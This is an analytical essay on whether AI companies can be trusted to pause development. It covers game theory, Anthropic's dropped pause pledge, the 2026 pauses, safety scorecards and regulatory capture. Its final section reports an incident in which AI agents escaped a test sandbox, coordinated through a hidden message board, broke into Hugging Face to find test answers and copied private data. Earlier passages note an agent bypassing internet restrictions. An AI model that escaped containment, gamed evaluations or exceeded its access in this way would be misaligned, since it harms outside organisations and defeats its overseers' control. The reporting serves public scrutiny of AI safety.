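| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

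If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in one without being reckless or greedy.

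One way out is for a regulator to fine any company that continues. If the fine is worth more than 1 point, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. With a fine of 1.5, a company that continues gets 1.5 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and −0.5 instead of 1 if its rival continues. The regulator needs the power to fine both companies. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before international agreement.

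Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies play repeatedly, and each will pause only as long as the other does. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Pausing forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ... = 3/(1 − d). Breaking the agreement is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). The pause holds if d is at least 0.5, because pausing is then worth at least as much as breaking the agreement.

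If the rival takes one extra round to notice the breach, the cheat collects 4 twice, and d has to be at least about 0.71. Quick detection therefore makes a pause easier to sustain, which is a practical reason to let inspectors in. None of this works if executives expect a single lead to decide everything, because d is then close to 0 and threats about later rounds don't deter cheating.

The game also changes if winning alone is dangerous. Suppose each company thinks that racing ahead of a paused rival would probably end in disaster, and values that outcome at 2.5 instead of 4. Then pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses, and continuing is still the best reply to a rival that continues. It is stable for both to pause or for both to continue, and the obstacle to pausing is that each company lacks confidence that the other will stop.

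Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that a mutual pause should be so hard to arrange. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are among the most powerful and capable people alive. She asks whether these four, if they decided together that they wanted a pause, would really fail to bring in the others they needed and work out how to police it. She also asks whether anyone has established that China's leader won't talk, or that he wants nothing the others could offer.

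Her post issues a challenge without a plan, and it leaves the policing to the people she is challenging. There are also more than two players, and each additional one makes an agreement harder to reach and check. But she is right that the table describes payoffs and that these people can change them. Their offers so far have been cautious, much like what a player facing the table's payoffs would say. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and Hassabis said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each of these statements applied only if companies in several countries stopped together under terms that all could verify, and no company offered to go first.

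### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic once went further. In the first version of its policy, it said that the safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge had an exception for extreme emergencies, though many people understood it as unconditional. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

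Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone, such as keeping its existing protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund read the new policy as committing Anthropic to the stronger measures only if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. A later revision added that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do.

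Anthropic gave several reasons for the change.

- The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were out before it ended.
- The American government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness.
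- One company could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".
- If Anthropic stopped while others went on, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The last reason is the prisoner's dilemma. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

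Williams and Freund also cite Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a reason not to admit it. This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own models have crossed a threshold, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, since Anthropic could have kept the pledge and asked someone else to decide when it applied.

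On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. By then Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the public lost less than the timing suggests.

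People who had relied on the pledge were angry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

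Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred a company that is open about its limits to one that makes a promise it won't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which explain why the company decided to proceed and cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic has continued to publish these reports, including one in August 2026.

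Their defence and the critics' complaint can both be right. If honesty required Anthropic to withdraw the promise, then the promise was never good evidence of what the company would do under pressure. Outsiders will reasonably discount the next such promise, whether it comes from Anthropic or another company.

Anthropic did keep another promise in the same policy, which was to add stronger protections, called ASL-3, once its models might help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It switched them on in May 2025, when it could not rule out that a model had reached that point, and they have stayed on since. The company had to build new filters, but by its own account the burden was reasonable. The promise it dropped was more demanding, and the company dropped it before having to act on it.

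### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped work several times in 2026, which they would not do in the simple game. How much these pauses show about companies' willingness to stop depends on whether the company lost anything by pausing, whether it had promised beforehand to pause, and whether outsiders could verify the pause.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its models attacked Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached outside organisations during tests, as it reported that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

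In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

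Anthropic's delay in November was different because it did not follow an incident. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead.

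| Decision | Costly? | Promised beforehand? | Checkable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August | Yes, by a few weeks | Partly: its framework requires a halt for a Critical model, which it had not yet declared Astra to be | Mostly OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic's pauses in August | Somewhat | No specific promise | Anthropic's word |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Yes, with no fixed end | No specific promise | OpenAI's word |
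| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, a planned launch | Partly: its framework requires adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges what is adequate | The missing launch is visible, the test results are not |
| Anthropic's delay in November | Yes, at least six weeks | No, Amodei presented it as voluntary | Partly, if evaluators inside the company may report on it |

The decisions in the middle column are the weakest evidence for self-governance. They show that both companies will sometimes give up time for safety, which is more than many critics expected, and the shelved launch is hard to explain as publicity since outsiders learned of it from a newspaper. But a company that decides for itself when and how long to pause has shown good judgement at best, not that it will stop when a rule requires it and its leaders would rather continue. The pauses in August and September also followed embarrassing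 failures, after which carrying on as before might have harmed the companies more than stopping.

It is also uncertain how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded. The staffing changes are stronger evidence of a sacrifice, because a company can resume training quickly, but taking senior people off the next model slows work on it for longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical people to alignment, security and related work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

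Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The period Anthropic will try on its own is about a fifth as long, which gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a safety measure.

### What the scorecards measure

Individual episodes are easy to cherry-pick, so several groups have tried to score companies systematically. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of 12 safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the Canadian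 company Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

These scores are low, but no AI company was trying to meet this benchmark. A fairer comparison in the same study combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could borrow most of these governance arrangements from banks or airlines without any new science, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't excuse their low scores in this area.

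Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies' documents say, and the companies may behave better or worse than that. They report that xAI, Elon Musk's company, did worse than its document promised. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing the test results its framework called for. The draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left out the limits. The study also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company dropped its pause pledge, and SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the study, had helped write the framework that came third, from G42 in Abu Dhabi.

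The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, arranged under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each area from A to F, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The five companies in both assessments compare as follows.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
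|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |

No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. This is a problem for the Race to the Top argument, because it suggests that companies also follow one another in lowering their standards.

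The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and two of its 37 indicators reflect this. One is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, and the other is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two can't account for an F. The grades are still opinions, and readers can't see how far the seven reviewers disagreed because the institute keeps their individual marks confidential. The finding about pause pledges is more solid because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

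Both scorecards apply standards that the companies never accepted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) instead scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. The average was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy. Secrecy about security is not unreasonable, but keeping a promise in secret does nothing for a company's credibility.

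The Seoul commitments of 2024 allow a cruder check, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list 12 that did and six that had not, among them the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise for a company to keep, and a sizeable minority didn't keep it. It is harder to tell whether the others follow their frameworks, because there is little evidence apart from what Anthropic and other companies report about themselves.

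### What would settle it

One well-documented case of a company stopping under its own rules would be better evidence about self-governance than another scorecard. The company would have to name the trigger and the consequence in advance, someone else would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and the company would have to stop even though its leaders wanted to continue and a rival was catching up. No case in the 2026 record meets all of these conditions. A fair count would also include the times a company crossed its own line and carried on, but only the companies now know how many there were.

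Anthropic's decision in January 2027 will be a partial test. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". An extension would be further evidence that the company is willing to delay. But Anthropic would be judging its own progress, so if training starts on time, outsiders won't know whether it met its standard or lowered it.

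The 14-day wait is a small commitment but a better test. Its length is specified, and if Anthropic keeps it after the trial, it will apply to every new model, so it could produce a series of results instead of one anecdote. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could record when each model finished training and when staff first used it for research. They would need the right to publish those dates without the company's permission. The most useful result would show whether Anthropic still observes the wait when a competitor has just released something better.

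## The argument that outside regulators face the same incentives

Sceptics of regulation think that giving a public official the power to stop an AI company only changes whose self-interest decides whether the company is stopped. The official may want a bigger budget or a later job in the industry, and the politicians above her want to win elections.

This argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

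1. Industries influence their regulators until the regulators serve them.
2. Governments race each other, as companies do.
3. Regulators depend on companies for information and staff.
4. Government agencies fail to coordinate, as teams inside a company do.

Influence and racing affect what a government wants, while dependence and poor coordination limit what it can do, even if its regulator's staff care only about safety.

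### How industries influence regulators

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can give an industry money or keep its competitors out, so companies have good reason to seek these favours. The customers who pay for them seldom organise to resist.

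ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to act together than large ones. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $10 a year each and brings five companies $200 million each. No customer will hire a lobbyist to save $10, but each company can spend millions on lobbying and still make a large profit. It is even harder to organise people to seek protection from a rare disaster, because nobody knows in advance whom the disaster would hurt.

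AI seems especially exposed to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) models the bargain between companies and regulators, and predicts capture when a company's gain from friendly rules is large compared with what the regulator loses by granting them.

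But Stigler's article supports less than people often claim. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket says he "overclaims". His main examples were truck weight limits and occupational licences, which are very different from rules on dangerous technology. Conversable Economist (2022) describes a milder version of his theory from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, in which a safety rule can help the public on balance and still favour big companies. For example, drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and a large company can bear that cost more easily than a small one.

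Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in "A Theory of Nonmarket Failure" (1979) that governments can fail even without industry influence. An agency can't judge itself by profits as a company can, so its staff adopt substitutes, such as a larger budget or control over information, which Wolf called "internalities". An agency can also cause harm outside its own field without having to pay for it, much as a factory can pollute a river. Wolf thought people had to choose, case by case, between imperfect markets and imperfect governments. On his view, a regulator's faults count against it only in comparison with the company's.

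### Studies of influence over AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. They counted a policy as captured only if it resulted from industry influence and harmed the public interest. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy met this test at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. The experts mostly feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas the older fear was that established companies would ask for strict rules to shut out newcomers.

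*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It sorts the ways companies capture regulation into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. That number is hard to interpret, partly because some of the mechanisms, such as breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a product can do, don't require a compliant regulator. Two people labelled each article, and before they discussed their answers, their labels matched exactly for only 21 of the 100. The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the paper's experts had collected, but in only 3% of the Reuters articles from a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

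In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one way companies might influence regulators, by overwhelming them with technical material. They analysed 2,664 comments that American agencies received on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. If companies were doing this, their comments should have contained the most evidence. At equal length, they contained less than those from universities, governments and civil society. But these comments are public, and a company that can arrange a private meeting has less need to submit one.

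*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because established groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, hospitals and universities, could use the regulator to protect themselves. This worry is reasonable, but it undercuts the idea that regulators have the same incentives as AI companies. If lawyers and AI companies push an official in opposite directions, that official's incentives differ from those of a chief executive with a launch date to meet.

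### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote the new industry and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated an earlier study of the worst accident a reactor could have, and estimated that it could kill as many as 45,000 people. Officials worried that publishing the results would hurt the industry, and the public did not see them until 1973.

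In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its water. Scientists from the government's own laboratories testified that they doubted the assumptions behind the AEC's rules, and the commission tightened those rules at the end of 1973. By then the AEC had lost much of the public's trust. Congress passed a law abolishing it in October 1974, and from January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated reactors while a separate agency promoted energy technology.

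Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission needed no bribe to give nuclear power the benefit of the doubt, because they believed in it. People at an AI company may treat their own model the same way.

The split only partly worked. Congress had removed the formal conflict of interest, but after the Three Mile Island accident a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. The new agency also had a coordination failure of its own. In September 1977, 18 months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had the same valve failure and operator error. The Ohio reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither got a clear warning to other plants.

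### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lacks the staff to check every part of a new design, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

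The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but left it relying on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing was competing with Airbus for orders, and its staff felt the pressure. Among employees who did checks for the FAA and answered a 2016 company survey, 39% reported undue pressure, according to congressional investigators. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA office that set training requirements, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA that MCAS had become more powerful,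 but the training office did not find out until after the first crash.

The FAA's staff then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could happen over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the plane on March 11, the European regulator on March 12, and the FAA on March 13.

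Sceptics of regulation can fairly cite this case, since the FAA had the legal power to act and did not use it in time. But Boeing's own employees did much of the checking, so the case counts at least as much against self-governance. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and by banning interference with them. China grounded the plane before the FAA did. It may have had mixed motives, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States, but it did not share the FAA's reasons to wait.

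### Washington in 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order that the company received at 5:21pm on June 12. The order barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer that evening.

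The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards, and it replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government relied on information from a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, another technology company.

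The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the order made the models safer or what would trigger the next one.

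Anthropic was also in a dispute with the same administration over military uses of its models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that President Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, that the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and that Anthropic had sued, alleging illegal retaliation. Because the June order was unexplained, people can suspect it was a punishment, though the dispute doesn't prove that. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government needed the power to block models in extraordinary situations, but he thought this decision fell short of a consistent, rules-based process.

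The agencies were not acting together either. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting new models only 10 days before the order. Anthropic says government testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Later that month, while the Pentagon dispute continued, the Commerce Department allowed selected government agencies to use Mythos 5.

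In September the government took a much gentler approach. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that calls for four layers of oversight at each company. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists them as internal controls, internal teams that check the controls, outside evaluators, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

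The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the document only "a start". When a reporter asked why the rules weren't tougher, Trump said the AI chiefs "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

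Trump's own enthusiasm for fast AI development explains the Accord at least as well as industry pressure does, so letting the industry police itself doesn't necessarily mean the government was captured. The Free Press Journal notes that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies both signed, had pushed for government guardrails, which is more than they got. Other companies may have lobbied against guardrails, and public requests for regulation can be insincere.

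On September 30, the day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so it doesn't have to rely on what they volunteer. But it usually acts against deception and unfair business practices after they occur, and it does not approve models before release.

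### The European Commission

The regulator's powers are clearer in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

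Most of the leading developers are American, so the Commission has less to gain from their success than the US government does. But the AI Office is also supposed to help AI grow in Europe, so, like the AEC, it both promotes and regulates a technology. Birhane and colleagues add that companies took part in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and that each draft was weaker than the last. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its new powers against a company that resists.

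### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. Critics saw this as a company writing its own rules. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only the largest developers and would require them to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It would also create a process for stopping a dangerous model, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Wiblin describe.

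1. Independent evaluators, whom the company may pay, assess the company and its models. If they find an imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists, they have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
2. The Commerce Secretary personally signs off on a detailed case and takes it to the federal district court in Washington, DC.
3. The government must prove an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The government must also show that nothing less restrictive would work.
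4. A judge decides without deferring to the department. Any order to stop expires after 45 days, and the government has to prove its case again to renew it.

The government would have to win about eight times to keep a model switched off for a year. No other federal agency could suspend a model under the bill, although the White House would keep existing tools such as export controls.

The bill would also override state laws that require safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports. The leaked text is unclear about whether states could still halt a model. It lists that power among those states would lose, but Wiblin points out that the list isn't connected to the clause that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the current draft. He thinks the drafters meant to take it away. In his view, the bill would mostly leave Anthropic to decide whether to stop. He suggests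 letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that the newsletter thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the conditions for using it must not be so strict that nobody ever does. He noted that a court could stop a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and that companies would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Anthropic planned to rewrite the section on state powers and was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks a lenient assessor.

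Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, replied that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He also warned that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than rival companies had done. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

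Anthropic has a serious reason to want a judge involved, because the June order is an example of what an unchecked official can do. Even Wiblin says he understands why the company doesn't want to give this administration wide discretion. But the draft guards mainly against a Commerce Secretary who acts too readily. It does little about one who never acts, and a secretary whose department exists to promote American business may well be reluctant to act. The AEC had the same problem. Letting state attorneys general go to court would help address inaction while keeping the judge, who protects Anthropic from abuse.

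The draft is good evidence that a company tried to influence the law, but not yet good evidence of capture. Congress hadn't passed it, and outsiders criticised it enough that Anthropic promised changes. The draft also doesn't fit Stigler's classic pattern, because it would exempt small competitors. If Congress adopted the high bar for stopping a model and the limits on the states largely because Anthropic wanted them, that would be much closer to what the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared.

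### Do governments race too?

Governments can face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies, with each afraid to pause while others continue. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that during the June shutdown, investors warned that it was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. When Lutnick announced that Fable 5 could return, he said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". He was clearly thinking about competition, though his statement doesn't show that it was the reason the shutdown ended.

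Within one country, however, a government can end the race by binding every competitor at once. In a rough example from June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request while Anthropic's models were under restrictions, so it could not take full advantage of its rival's trouble. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". He objected to how officials used their power, which a better procedure could address.

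Governments can also slow a race with each other in ways that companies can't. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of nuclear missiles. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the treaty ended in 2019, but it lasted three decades between governments that trusted each other far less than American AI companies do.

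### Why a second imperfect check can help

Regulators earn nothing when a model goes on sale. A week's delay may cost the company millions in revenue but has little effect on the officials, who will take much of the blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster. Officials may therefore be too cautious, which is a different fault from a company's. With a binding rule, companies also don't need to agree among themselves to slow down, which could break competition law.

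A hypothetical example illustrates the value of that difference. Suppose Corvid's own safety review misses 20% of dangerous models and a regulator's review misses 50%. If the regulator's mistakes are unrelated to Corvid's, only 10% of dangerous models get past both (0.2 × 0.5), so even a less accurate regulator halves the number that get through. But if the regulator mostly reads Corvid's own test reports, and so misses 90% of the dangerous models that Corvid missed, 18% get past both and the regulator has added very little.

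A second check also holds back more safe models. If Corvid wrongly holds back 5% of safe models and the regulator wrongly holds back 10%, together they hold back 14.5%, again assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic would count Fable 5 among the safe models wrongly held back.

The regulator's independence matters more than its skill. It needs its own testers, a legal right to see the companies' data, and funding that does not depend on their goodwill. Hiring is difficult because, as *Both eyes open* (2023) points out, the same people are often qualified to work for the industry and for its regulator, and they may share a view of the risks. Better pay and a waiting period before officials can join a company they have regulated would help somewhat. Fixed terms would make it harder for a president to dismiss a regulator who says no, and publishing the reasons for an order like the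 one in June would make it easier to challenge. Courts and outside auditors can also serve as checks, provided that they don't make the same mistakes as the companies and the regulator.

### Which of the four claims survive

The evidence best supports the claim about dependence and only partly supports the claim about racing. The claims about influence and coordination describe real dangers, but neither shows that a regulator would be as unreliable as a company judging itself.

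| Claim | How well it survives | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influences regulators | Attempts are plain, but nobody has shown that AI companies control their regulators | For the claim: records of an agency weakening a rule against its own staff's advice after private lobbying. Against it: a large penalty on a politically favoured company |
| Governments race each other | Yes between countries, but one government can stop a race among its own companies | A limit on training that rival governments accept and can verify |
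| Regulators depend on companies | Largely true, and worst where the company does the checking | Regulators regularly finding serious dangers that companies' own tests had missed |
| Agencies fail to coordinate | True of the NRC and the FAA, and of Washington in June 2026 | Agencies handling the next emergency under one published procedure |

Even if all four claims were completely true, they would only lower the public's confidence in regulators, without giving anyone a reason to believe a company's promises.

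## Whether warnings inside companies reach the people who can act

If divided teams make a company unsafe, its incidents should follow a pattern in which someone notices trouble early but the people who could stop it hear too late or not at all. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their incidents in 2026 to check for this pattern.

A company may also respond late because of a conflict of interest, or because nobody there understood the danger and so there was no warning to pass on. The second problem calls for research and monitoring, and clearer reporting lines would do little to fix it.

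### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the sandbox, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers, and copied private data. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to show what its staff knew at each stage.

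| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
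| July 4–5 | An internal software service failed, and responders found that it had been deeply compromised | They took it offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The leaders of the response were not aware of the message board or what it meant | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI had not noticed that its agents were online again | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
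| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began containing the agents and told Hugging Face |

The first missed handoff came in late May. OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the message board or say whom it told. The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack. Some of the agents' workarounds earned reward during training, which made the model more likely to try similar ones again. The agents that built a new message board on July 8 came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

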